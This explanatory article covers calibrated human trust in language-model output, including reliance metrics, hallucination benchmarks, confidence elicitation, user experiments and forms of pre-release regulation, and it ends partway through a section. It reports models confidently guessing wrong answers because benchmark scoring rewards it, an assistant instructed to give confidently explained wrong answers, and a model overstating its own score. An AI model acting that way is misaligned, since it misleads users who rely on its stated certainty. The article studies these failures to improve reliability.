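# Calibrated trust in AI-generated text and the case for regulation before release

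## What does it mean to trust generated text the right amount?

Trust in AI-generated text is calibrated when it rises and falls with the chance that the text is right. The text comes from large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. People use them to answer questions, summarise documents, draft letters and write code, but some of the output is wrong. People who believe all of it will act on the errors, but they would lose the help if they believed none of it.

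A language model builds a reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. The probabilities come from training, in which a developer adjusts billions of internal numbers until the model predicts a vast body of human writing well. The developer then adjusts them again towards replies that raters or automatic checks score highly. Training favours smooth phrasing more consistently than true statements, and the basic procedure doesn't check the finished sentence against the facts. (Many assistants can now gather outside evidence by searching the web or running code, but they write up the results using the same procedure.) A model can therefore write as fluently about an imaginary court case as about a real one. Researchers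 use the word hallucination for false or invented content that a model presents as fact.

Fluency is some evidence of knowledge in human writing, since a person who writes easily about contract law has usually studied it. This doesn't hold for generated text, but readers are slow to stop relying on it. *Appropriate reliance on GenAI* (2024), a review of about 50 papers by Passi, Dhanorkar and Vorvoreanu for Microsoft, notes that checking long output takes effort and that users often treat its fluency, length and speed as signs of accuracy.

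### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Most of the vocabulary for this problem comes from engineers and psychologists who faced it decades ago in autopilots and factory controllers. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), define trust as the attitude that an agent will help achieve a person's goals in a situation of uncertainty and vulnerability. Reliance is behaviour, such as leaving the autopilot on or pasting the generated paragraph into a report. Trustworthiness is the system's actual capability at the task.

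How much people rely on a system can differ from how much they trust it. Lee and See describe trust as part of a chain that runs from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, but other factors also affect behaviour. An operator may trust a controller but have no time to engage it. Self-confidence also matters, because operators who are sure of themselves and doubt the machine tend to take manual control.

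A recent experiment shows the same gap with a chat assistant. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) gave 180 people prepared answers to everyday planning problems, such as choosing a flat or arranging a group dinner. Half of the participants first answered two questions from the assistant about their preferences. They accepted 60% of its responses unchanged, against 46% in the other group, yet both groups reported the same general trust in the assistant, so a trust questionnaire alone would have missed the difference.

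Lee and See define calibration as the match between a person's trust and the system's capability. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. They take two terms for the behaviour that can follow from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is over-reliance on automation, and disuse is neglecting or underusing it. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* misused automation when they did not step in after the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse occurred in some paper mills, where operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

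Lee and See add two properties of trust. Resolution is how finely a person's trust distinguishes more capable from less capable automation, and specificity is whether the person trusts a particular function at a particular moment or the system as a whole. Specificity is especially hard to achieve with a language model, because one text box handles tax questions, poems and drug doses, and skill at one is a poor guide to skill at another. Lee and See advised designers to "Design for appropriate trust not greater trust", which can conflict with commercial interests.

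### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Over-reliance on generated text means accepting a wrong output or delegating a task to a system that isn't capable of it. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of lawyers who filed a court brief citing six non-existent cases that a model had supplied. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct output that would have helped. It is recorded less often because people don't report good advice they didn't take.

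A single score cannot capture both failures. Suppose an assistant gives 100 answers, 90 of them right. One editor accepts everything. Her colleague rejects 20 answers, the 10 wrong ones and 10 of the right ones. Each of them made the appropriate choice 90 times out of 100, so an overall score ranks them level, though one editor never catches an error and the other catches all of them. Two rates separate them:

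| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers rejected |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Editor who accepts everything | 90 of 90 (100%) | 0 of 10 (0%) |
| Editor who rejects 20 | 80 of 90 (89%) | 10 of 10 (100%) |

The experiment by Zheng and colleagues shows why this matters in practice. Each participant saw one sound response and two that broke a stated requirement. In the group that answered questions first, acceptance of sound responses was 76%, against 61% in the other group, and acceptance of flawed ones was 52% against 39%. Anyone reporting only the sound responses would call the questions a success. (A participant could also turn down a sound response as a matter of taste, so the researchers did not count every such rejection as under-reliance.)

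Some experimenters use a stricter pair of rates that starts from the person's own first answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the right answer when they began wrong and the AI was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their right answer when the AI was wrong. Both rates leave out cases where the person and the AI initially agreed, because nobody can tell whether the person followed the AI or simply thought the same. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found ten that used the stricter pair and ten that judged only the final choice. The two groups' results cannot be compared directly, because a person who starts wrong, gets wrong advice and stays wrong counts as over-reliant when only the final choice is judged but is not counted under the stricter pair.

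Researchers also disagree about whether accepting a wrong answer is always a mistake. Passi and colleagues relay an example from Fok and Weld, in which a person is right 60% of the time and an AI 99.999% of the time. The person is unsure and follows the AI in a rare case where it is wrong. The reliance was inappropriate if judged by its outcome, but sensible as a strategy. Lee and See make a related point about monitoring machines: a pattern that balances the effort of watching against the chance of failure can be the best available even though some failures go unnoticed.

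The strategic view seems right for a single decision. If one answer in 100 is wrong and an error takes 50 minutes to repair, checking every answer saves an average of half a minute per answer, so a two-minute check isn't worthwhile. If the error is a wrong drug dose, it is. How much to rely on an answer therefore depends on the stakes, even though confidence in it should depend only on how likely it is to be correct. But the strategy is only as good as the person's estimate of that likelihood, and researchers need a way to score the estimate.

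### Scoring confidence

Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, showed people a model's answers with explanations and asked for the probability that each answer was correct. They scored the replies with two statistics. Expected calibration error (ECE) measures the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct:

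$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|\mathrm{conf}(B_m) - \mathrm{acc}(B_m)\bigr|$$

The researcher sorts the *N* answers into *M* bins by stated confidence, such as 80–90% and 90–100%. *B<sub>m</sub>* is the *m*-th bin, and |*B<sub>m</sub>*| is the number of answers in it. conf(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the average confidence in that bin, and acc(*B<sub>m</sub>*) is the share of its answers that are correct. The formula averages the absolute difference between the two across all bins, giving larger bins more weight. A score of zero means that average confidence matches accuracy in every bin.

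The area under the curve (AUC) measures discrimination, the ability to give correct answers higher confidence than incorrect ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer received more confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half:

$$\mathrm{AUC} = \frac{1}{N_{pos}\,N_{neg}} \sum_{i=1}^{N_{pos}} \sum_{j=1}^{N_{neg}} \Bigl[\, I(C_i > C_j) + \tfrac{1}{2}\, I(C_i = C_j) \Bigr]$$

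*N<sub>pos</sub>* is the number of correct answers and *N<sub>neg</sub>* the number of incorrect ones. *C<sub>i</sub>* is the confidence in the *i*-th correct answer, *C<sub>j</sub>* the confidence in the *j*-th incorrect one, and *I* equals 1 when the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. (Steyvers and colleagues print the formula without the half for ties, which makes no difference when ties are rare and a large one below.)

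Reader A sees 100 answers, of which 70 are right, and is 90% confident in each. All the answers fall into one bin, with confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70, so her expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.20. She gives right and wrong answers the same confidence, so her area under the ROC curve (AUC) is 0.5.

Reader B is 90% confident in 60 answers and 40% confident in the other 40:

| Reader B's confidence | Right | Wrong | Share right |
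| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90% | 54 | 6 | 90% |
| 40% | 16 | 24 | 40% |

Confidence equals accuracy in both bins, so his ECE is 0. To compute the AUC, we pair each of the 70 right answers with each of the 30 wrong ones, which gives 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs. The right answer has the higher confidence in 54 × 24 = 1,296 pairs. The two are tied in 54 × 6 + 16 × 24 = 708 pairs, and each tie counts as half, which adds 354. His AUC is (1,296 + 354) / 2,100, or about 0.79.

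Neither statistic can replace the other. A third reader who is 70% confident in everything has a perfect ECE of 0 and an AUC of 0.5. She knows how good the model is overall but not which answers to check. If Reader B had reported 100% and 60%, his ECE would rise to 0.14, but his AUC would stay the same because he would still rank the answers in the same order. The difference matters for judging remedies, because a general warning that makes everyone a little more doubtful could eliminate Reader A's calibration error without helping her find any mistakes.

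ECE does not show whether people are too confident or too doubtful, and it needs a lot of data. Each participant rated only 40 answers, so Steyvers and colleagues computed ECE for whole groups, although they computed AUC for each person. In a group's ECE, one person's excess confidence can cancel another's doubt within a bin.

### Measuring what readers do

People rarely attach a probability to what they read, so many experimenters watch behaviour instead. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses two common measures. The agreement fraction, or agreement rate, is the share of all decisions in which the person's final answer matches the AI's. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switched to the AI's answer. The switch fraction is the better sign of influence, since people who agreed from the start may not have relied on the AI at all.

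For numerical answers there is a finer measure, weight of advice:

$$\mathrm{WOA} = \frac{\text{final answer} - \text{first answer}}{\text{advice} - \text{first answer}}$$

In *GPT has become financially literate* (2023), participants worked out the monthly payment needed to reach a goal, saw the average of 20 answers from a GPT model, and gave a final figure. The weight a person gives to advice is the change in their answer divided by the gap between their first answer and the advice. Someone who starts at 100, sees advice of 200 and settles on 150 has a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means no movement and 1 means full adoption. Measuring only how close the final answer is to the advice is not enough, as *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018) explains, because the person may have revised their answer a lot or not at all. The ratio becomes unreliable when the advice is close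 to the first answer, as *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) points out. A person who starts at 100, sees 102 and moves to 105 has a weight of 2.5, which means very little.

None of these measures depends on whether the advice was right. Raees and Papangelis criticize the agreement and switch fractions for this, and the same criticism applies to weight of advice.

Trust is harder to measure when answers are long. Ibrahim and colleagues observe that agreement and switch fraction require an answer that is simply right or wrong, whereas a reader of generated text may adopt its general direction, doubt one claim and copy a sentence from the middle. Zheng and colleagues used responses of about 200 words, with one paragraph for each of three choices, and each flawed response had exactly one bad paragraph. In the group that went straight to the answer, people accepted 39% of flawed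 responses whole, but they left the bad paragraph unchanged in 57% of cases. The difference implies that in about 18% of cases people asked for a change to a sound paragraph and left the flawed one as it was. An agreement rate for whole answers would count those cases as rejections of bad advice.

The switch fraction requires a first answer to switch from, and someone who asks a chatbot to plan a trip usually has none. If the whole trip counts as one decision, a reader who accepts a correct hotel and an impossible train is scored as having switched, and the score doesn't show which part was the mistake. Weight of advice also requires a first answer, and the answers must be numbers. It could apply to a budget figure in the plan, but not to the itinerary as a whole, because two itineraries have no halfway point between them.

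*Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) gets round this problem by planting misinformation and measuring over-reliance by how far it influenced participants' final work. This works for long text, but only where the experimenter knows what is false. Ibrahim and colleagues would go further and ask whether users achieved what they wanted, which also covers advice with no agreed right answer. However, outcomes also depend on luck and many other factors besides the text.

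### Four kinds of duty before release

Readers can match their trust to a model's reliability only if they know something about how often it errs, and some errors injure people who never saw the text. Both are reasons to put duties on companies. The provider develops a model or system and puts it on the market, and the deployer uses it in its own work or publications, as a newspaper or a hospital might. Pre-deployment regulation consists of four kinds of legal duty that a company must meet before it releases a model or puts it to a given use.

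A duty to disclose requires a company to give information to readers or the public. The company may have to publish a model's known limits, or mark its output with a label saying that a model generated the text or a watermark, which is a hidden statistical pattern that software can detect. Under a disclosure duty alone, a company can still release a bad model as long as it describes the model honestly.

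A duty to test requires a company to produce evidence about how its model behaves. How strict that duty is depends on details that summaries of a law often omit, such as who runs the tests and whether any result blocks release. Without a pass mark, a company can test a model, get poor results and still release it lawfully.

A duty to notify requires a company to tell an authority about a model before releasing it, usually by submitting specified information. After notifying the authority and waiting for any required period, the company may release the model unless the authority intervenes.

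Approval regulation, the strictest form of pre-deployment regulation, makes release illegal until an authority has judged the evidence and consented. It differs from notification most plainly when the authority does nothing. If a regulator is too short of staff to review a company's new medical assistant, the company can still sell it under a notification rule but must wait under an approval rule. The names in a statute can mislead, because a "notification" rule with a long waiting period and a broad power to object works much like approval, and an "approval" rule that treats silence as consent works much like notification.

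## How often are language models wrong, and do they signal it?

A language model's error rate depends on the questions it is asked. A model that reliably names the capital of France may still get a sixth of specialist questions wrong. How much a reader trusts an answer should depend on how often the model errs on similar questions and whether its wrong answers include any sign of doubt.

### Guessing on hard factual questions

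*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of factual recall run by Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests models independently of their developers. The original set has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in fields such as law, health and software engineering. An automated agent writes the questions from authoritative sources and drops those that are ambiguous or too easy. The model being tested has no web search or other tools and is instructed to answer only if confident, since no answer is better than a wrong one. A second model grades each reply as correct, partially correct, incorrect or not attempted. For a question on the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct, and a reply that the model isn't certain counts as not attempted.

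The firm calls its measure of guessing the hallucination rate:

$$\text{hallucination rate} = \frac{i}{p + i + a}$$

Here *i* is the number of incorrect answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones and *a* the number of questions the model declined. The formula excludes correct answers, so the rate measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't give a fully correct one.

The rate varies widely among the latest models. Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) puts it at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol. Three weeks earlier, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and the older GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

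Astra's rate of 59% is the share of wrong answers among the questions it did not get right, not among all its answers. Only Claude Fable 5.2 answered more of the questions correctly. The share of all questions that a model gets wrong is its hallucination rate multiplied by the share it did not get right. Carbon was right on 58% of questions and had a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 5% of all questions wrong (11% of the remaining 42%). Opus 5.5's accuracy follows from its net score of 48, which is the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect. If *c* is the percentage correct, then *c* − 0.5 × (100 − *c*) = 48, so *c* is about 65.

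| Per 100 questions (rounded) | Right | Wrong | Partly right or declined | Wrong share of right and wrong answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65 | 17 | 17 | 21% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58 | 5 | 37 | 7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48 | 2 | 50 | 4% |

The last column best reflects a user's position, because the user has an answer and wonders whether it is right. On these questions, about one in five of Opus 5.5's definite answers is wrong, compared with one in 24 of Argon's. But Opus 5.5 also gives 17 right answers per 100 that Argon doesn't.

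These figures overstate the errors in everyday use, because the questions are hard by design and most assistants can look things up. They also depend on the question set. At the end of September, Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reported a rate of 15% for Argon and 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The firm then revised the test, removing questions that were public or had become too easy, adding new ones and fixing ambiguous or erroneous ones (Artificial Analysis, 2026). On the new set, Argon's rate was 4% and Astra's was 50%, so the gap between the two models remained large.

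Models have improved a great deal in a year. In November 2025, Jackson and colleagues found that only three of 36 models gave more right answers than wrong ones. GPT-5 at high effort answered 39% of questions correctly and gave wrong answers to 81% of the rest (its hallucination rate), or about 49 wrong answers per 100 questions. By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra was giving about 19. But Jackson and colleagues also found that general capability did not reliably predict a low hallucination rate, and GPT-6.2 Astra guesses more often than the model it replaced.

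### One success and many

Easy questions test whether a model that can do a task does it every time. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) gave 18 models 544 elementary tasks in text and images, such as counting the mugs without steam in a photograph. The tasks come in families of four. Each family has one original question and three variations in wording, objects or layout (Faisal, 2026, *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*).

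The five best models got 96% to 98% of the tasks right on a single try. When they had to succeed consistently across repeated tries and the variations, their average fell to 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five could solve something in every family when one success in four tries was enough, so they mostly had the ability but didn't always apply it. GPT-6.2 Astra had the top score of 92.4% but also the 59% guessing rate, so consistency on easy tasks evidently doesn't keep a model from guessing on hard ones.

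A user who has seen a model succeed once has learned little about how often it fails, because even a model that fails half the time has a 50% chance of succeeding on one try. A long run of successes is also weaker evidence than it feels, since a model that fails one time in ten has about a 12% chance of getting through 20 tries without an error. The user's next task is also seldom the same as the last one, so past successes may not predict how the model will do on it.

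How much a model's errors matter depends on the use. A 97% success rate is good enough for someone who asks one easy question and can see whether the answer makes sense, but poor for an office that has a model sort letters unattended. At that rate, the chance of sorting 20 letters in a row correctly is only 54%.

The test probably understates how reliable models are with text. Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. Unlike ordinary easy questions, the test's original questions were also selected for difficulty, since the designers kept one only if at least one of five earlier models had failed it in four attempts.

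### Why guessing pays

Inconsistency explains some errors, but it doesn't explain why a model answers when told to stay silent if unsure. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

They trace such answers to both stages of training. In the first stage the model learns to imitate a vast body of text. Sentences about birthdays contain dates, so the imitation contains dates too, even for a person whose birthday the text never mentions. To make this precise, Kalai and colleagues compare writing with an easier task, in which the model sorts a half-and-half mixture of valid statements and random errors. The model "accepts" a statement if it assigns it a high enough probability. They prove that

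$$\mathrm{err} \;\ge\; 2\,\mathrm{err}_{\mathrm{sort}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

The term err is the share of the model's output that contains an error, and err<sub>sort</sub> is the share of statements that it sorts wrongly. |*V*| and |*E*| are the numbers of possible valid and erroneous statements. *δ* measures miscalibration and is usually small after the first stage. Birthdays follow no pattern, so err<sub>sort</sub> is close to one half for an unseen person. There are 364 wrong dates for each right one, so |*V*|/|*E*| is tiny. Under the bound, the error rate is then close to 100%, even if every sentence in the training text was true.

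A related result is based on the share of facts that occur exactly once in the training text, which is a standard statistical estimate of how much is missing from the text. If 20% of the birthdays in the text occur once, a model that has completed only the first stage of training should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong.

A finished product can still avoid false answers. A model that always replied "I don't know" would make no errors, and OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the research, stresses that models can abstain when uncertain. The second stage of training could teach them to do this, but Kalai and colleagues argue that it often doesn't because developers tune models to do well on tests, and most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or a blank.

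Suppose two models each know the answers to 60 questions out of 100, and on the other 40 their best guess has a 25% chance of being right. Model A declines to answer those 40, while Model B guesses and, on average, gets 10 right and 30 wrong.

| Points lost per wrong answer | Model A's score | Model B's score | Confidence above which answering pays |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 60 | 70 | 0% |
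| 1/3 | 60 | 60 | 25% |
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| 3 | 60 | −20 | 75% |

The last column comes from comparing the average scores for answering and abstaining. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses *k* points, and the chance of being right is *q*, answering earns *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) on average and abstaining earns 0. Answering is better when *q* is greater than *k*/(1 + *k*), so with no penalty, any guess that has a chance of being right is better than abstaining.

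AA-Omniscience subtracts one point for each wrong answer (*k* = 1), and the size of this penalty affects which model looks better. On the September question set, Argon gave 50 right answers and about 7.5 wrong ones per 100, and GPT-6 Astra gave 63 and about 19. Their net scores were almost equal, at 42 and 43. If each error subtracted three points, Argon would lead by roughly 27 to 6. Astra might be a reasonable choice for pub quiz practice, but not for a pharmacist, whose errors can harm patients.

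Kalai and colleagues want the main tests to stop penalising abstention. They think adding specialised hallucination tests would change little while the popular rankings still reward guesses. A version of their argument appeared in *Nature* as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (2026). The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a prominent ranking, has moved some way towards what they propose. It now gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and 5% to avoiding wrong answers.

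The mathematics of the incentive is sound, but it is less certain how much of the guessing the incentive causes. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic compete on the same public tests, yet their models' guessing rates range from 4% to 59%, so developers evidently have considerable freedom to choose how often their models guess.

### Three ways to obtain a model's confidence

To abstain at the right times, a model needs an internal signal that distinguishes answers likely to be correct from those that aren't. A high guessing rate could mean that this signal is poor, or that it is good and the model answers anyway. To find out which, researchers have to extract the model's confidence in its answers and compare it with whether those answers are correct.

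The method that needs the least computation is to read the token probabilities that the model computes as it writes. In a multiple-choice test, a probability of 0.8 on the letter B counts as 80% confidence in B. For a longer answer, the software multiplies the probabilities, so a name made of three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.95 gets 0.68. This can work very well. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives an expected calibration error of 0.007 for GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice questions after the first stage of training. The second stage, which turned the model into an assistant, worsened its calibration, raising the error to 0.074.

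Token probabilities also measure confidence in a particular wording rather than in the claim it expresses. If a model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.5 and "It's Paris" 0.4, neither looks certain, though together they put 90% on Paris. Long answers get very low probabilities whether or not they are true. Researchers can reduce this problem by sampling several answers and checking whether they agree in meaning, but this takes several times as much computation. When a model writes out its reasoning first, the reasoning has usually settled the answer before the model states it, so the final tokens can have a probability near 1 even when the reasoning is bad.

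Another approach is to ask the model whether its own answer is true. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, had a model answer a question, then showed it both and asked whether the answer was true or false. The confidence is the probability that the model assigns to "true". The model is judging the claim itself, so the choice of wording matters less, and the method worked better when the model first saw several of its own alternative answers. But the same model writes and judges the answer, so if it learned a popular myth in training, it may well repeat the myth and then judge it true. The method also takes a second query, and one verdict is a crude summary of a page that contains 30 claims.

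The last method is to ask the model to state its confidence as a number, which any user can do because it requires no access to the probabilities. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) found in *Just Ask for Calibration* that for assistants such as ChatGPT and GPT-4, the stated numbers were typically better calibrated than the token probabilities, often with about half the calibration error. This makes sense if the second stage of training distorts the probabilities. But a stated number is also generated text, and it can imitate the way people talk about confidence. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) found in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* that the models they tested tended to be overconfident when stating their confidence.

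A language model's stated confidence can be badly wrong. Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident* reports an experiment at Carnegie Mellon University in which people and models estimated their scores before and after a series of tasks. When asked to identify 20 hand-drawn sketches, Google's Gemini predicted it would get about 10 right, got fewer than one right on average, and afterwards estimated that it had got more than 14. People were overconfident too, but they typically lowered their estimates after a disappointing result. The models tested are now several generations old, and estimating a total score isn't the same as stating confidence in one answer, so the result is more a reason for caution about relying on models' stated confidence than a measure of current models.

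The two methods that rely on probabilities suit developers, who can use them to decide when a model should search the web or decline to answer. Chat users rarely see those probabilities and have to go by the wording, which can sound much more certain than the probabilities warrant.

### Training for calibrated confidence

Developers can also train a model to state numbers that deserve belief. The usual tool is a proper scoring rule, a formula under which the best policy is to report the true probability. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) uses a reward of this form:

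$$R = y - (y - r)^2$$

Here *y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *r* is the stated confidence as a fraction. A wrong answer at 90% confidence scores −0.81, while a wrong answer at 30% scores −0.09. If the model's answers to some type of question are right 70% of the time, the squared term lowers the score by an average of 0.25 when the model states 90% confidence and 0.21 when it states 70%, which is the smallest average reduction any stated confidence can give.

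The first term is needed because, with the squared term alone, a model could earn a perfect score by giving answers that are certain to be wrong and stating 0% confidence in them. When right answers earn a point, a calibrated model whose answer has a chance *q* of being right has an expected score of *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This grows with *q*, so the model also scores best by choosing the likeliest answer.

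*Rewarding Doubt* (2025) uses a logarithmic rule, which penalizes confident errors more heavily. If the model states confidence *r*, the reward is ln(*r*) for a right answer and ln(1 − *r*) for a wrong one, so a wrong answer scores about −0.9 at 60% confidence and −4.6 at 99%.

In experiments, models trained with the logarithmic rule became much better calibrated, even on kinds of task outside their training. Damani and colleagues found that ordinary training on right and wrong answers made calibration worse, while their combined reward improved it without reducing accuracy. This supports the view that much of the overconfidence comes from the reward rather than from a fixed limit of the technology.

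But the methods depend on having known correct answers. A trainer can mark a date or a sum as right or wrong, but a letter of advice may contain many sound claims, one false one and some that nobody can check. A well-calibrated model can also be poor at discrimination, the ability to give its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones.

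## Do people believe generated answers more than they should?

A model's internal confidence helps readers only if the text conveys it. Steyvers and colleagues measured how much of it the text conveys by comparing models' internal probabilities with the estimates of 301 people in the United States, who saw only the answers and explanations.

GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions in a few words. In the first round, 122 participants read the explanations that the models wrote by default. The table gives the AUC, the chance that a right answer gets more confidence than a wrong one:

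| Model | Questions | AUC of the model's confidence | AUC of readers' confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | Multiple choice | 0.751 | 0.589 |
| PaLM 2 | Multiple choice | 0.746 | 0.602 |
| GPT-4o | Trivia | 0.781 | 0.592 |

Readers were only a little better than chance (0.5) at telling right answers from wrong ones. The models had a fairly good signal of which answers were right, but their explanations didn't convey it.

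Steyvers and colleagues also found a calibration gap, meaning that readers' confidence had a much larger calibration error than the model's own. On the exam questions, this was mainly because readers overestimated how often the models were right. Knowing the subject didn't seem to help. In the GPT-3.5 experiments, people who rated their own expertise above 50% had a calibration error of 0.289, compared with 0.292 for the rest.

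The size of this gap depends partly on the choice of questions. The researchers picked questions that spread the model's confidence from low to high, which left the models right only 50% to 63% of the time. Someone who had learned from everyday use that chatbots are usually right would be overconfident on such a set without being overconfident in daily life. The poor discrimination is harder to explain away, because a reader who can spot errors should be able to do so however many there are. (The wide spread of confidence probably raised the models' AUC, though, and so widened the difference between models and readers.)

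### Making the wording match the confidence

In the second round, another 179 people read explanations that the models had rewritten to begin with a phrase such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Some explanations were long, some were short, and some were just that phrase and the answer. Readers had less confidence in the unsure versions. They also had more confidence in longer explanations, although the extra words didn't help them tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Their average AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 with only the phrase and the answer.

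The researchers had assigned these styles without regard to the model's confidence. To estimate the effect of honest wording, they reanalyzed only the ratings where the style happened to match the model's confidence, such as an "I am not sure" explanation for a low-confidence answer. In this subset, the calibration gap was substantially narrower and readers were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But this was a simulation, and no participant used an assistant whose wording always matched its confidence. People who did might learn to rely on the opening phrase more than these participants did.

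In the multiple-choice experiments, participants also picked their own answer after seeing the model's. Matched wording improved their judgments of the model's answers but left the accuracy of their own unchanged, because people who learned that an answer was doubtful still didn't know the right one and couldn't look it up, as they could have outside the experiment. They agreed with the model 82% of the time. When they overruled it, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those same questions.

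All three models are old and far weaker than those of late 2026, so the figures aren't estimates for current assistants. But most chat users still judge an answer by its wording, as these participants did.

### An assistant that is wrong half the time

In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) studied what people do with a generated answer in three experiments with 1,372 people. Each person tried to solve seven puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5 cents.

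Participants with access to the assistant, which ran on GPT-4o, could choose whether to consult it on each puzzle. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer on about half of the puzzles and the tempting wrong answer on the others, always with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment took place in a laboratory with 359 people, 121 of whom had no assistant:

| Condition | Puzzles answered correctly |
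| --- | --- |
| No assistant | 45.8% |
| Assistant available and right | 71.0% |
| Assistant available and wrong | 31.5% |

People opened the chat with the assistant on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 92.7% of its right answers and 79.8% of its wrong ones. People with the assistant were also more confident in their answers overall, at 77% against 65% for those without it, and their confidence didn't fall reliably when they had received more wrong answers.

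Shaw and Nave call this pattern cognitive surrender, which means adopting a machine's answer with minimal scrutiny. They contrast it with cognitive offloading, in which people hand over part of a task but keep judging the result. But the experiments didn't measure scrutiny directly. Shaw and Nave counted every wrong answer that a person adopted from the chat as surrender, even if the person might have worked out "10 cents" alone and then seen the assistant give the same answer. This probably happened often, since people without the assistant got more than half of the puzzles wrong and each puzzle tends to produce the same mistake.

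When the assistant was wrong, having it available lowered accuracy by 14.3 percentage points. People opened the chat on 52.8% of those puzzles. If the whole drop came from puzzles where they opened it, accuracy on those puzzles fell by about 27 points (14.3 / 0.528). So in 100 consultations that produced a wrong answer, people adopted it about 80 times, but they would otherwise have been right in only about 27 of those cases. Wrong answers therefore caused errors much less often than the 79.8% adoption rate suggests, though 27 extra errors per 100 consultations is still a lot.

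### Hurry, pay and feedback

The second experiment, with 485 people, tested the effect of time pressure. About half of the participants had 30 seconds per puzzle and the rest had no limit. Everyone also did one puzzle without the assistant, and on that puzzle the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%.

People under time pressure were no more inclined to follow wrong answers than people with no time limit. They followed 72.3% of the wrong answers they received, compared with 74.6% for those with no limit. But they had less time to find the right answer after rejecting a wrong one. Pooling all three experiments, Shaw and Nave found that people under time pressure rejected a wrong answer and then solved the puzzle in only 6.2% of cases, about 12 percentage points less than without time pressure.

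When the assistant was right, it also made up for much of the lost time. Hurried participants who used it at least twice solved 71.3% of the puzzles it got right and 12.1% of those it got wrong.

In the third experiment, 450 people solved puzzles online. One group earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned right after each puzzle whether they had solved it. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice, compared with 20.0% in the group without pay or feedback. They also followed slightly more of the right advice (92.2% compared with 87.6%), so they had become better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious. They still adopted more than half of the wrong answers.

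Shaw and Nave gave pay and feedback together, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered. Feedback could have taught people that the assistant was unreliable, while pay could have made them work harder on the puzzles themselves. Some of the improvement probably came from effort or practice, because the paid group was also much more accurate without the assistant, at 64.2% against 42.4%.

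Overall, the paid group solved 63.3% of puzzles with the assistant, about the same as without it. The assistant did help the unpaid group, who weren't trying very hard, even though it was wrong half the time. They solved 49.6% of puzzles with it and 42.4% without it.

After every puzzle, this experiment also asked people how confident they were. They were more often right when they felt surer, but on average they were as confident when the assistant had been wrong as when it had been right.

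### What happens when errors are rarer

No widely used assistant gets half of such puzzles wrong. The number of errors people adopt depends on how often the assistant errs as well as how often they follow it, so a high follow rate may do little harm if errors are rare. The next table applies the results of the first experiment to assistants with different error rates, assuming that people behave in the same way with all of them:

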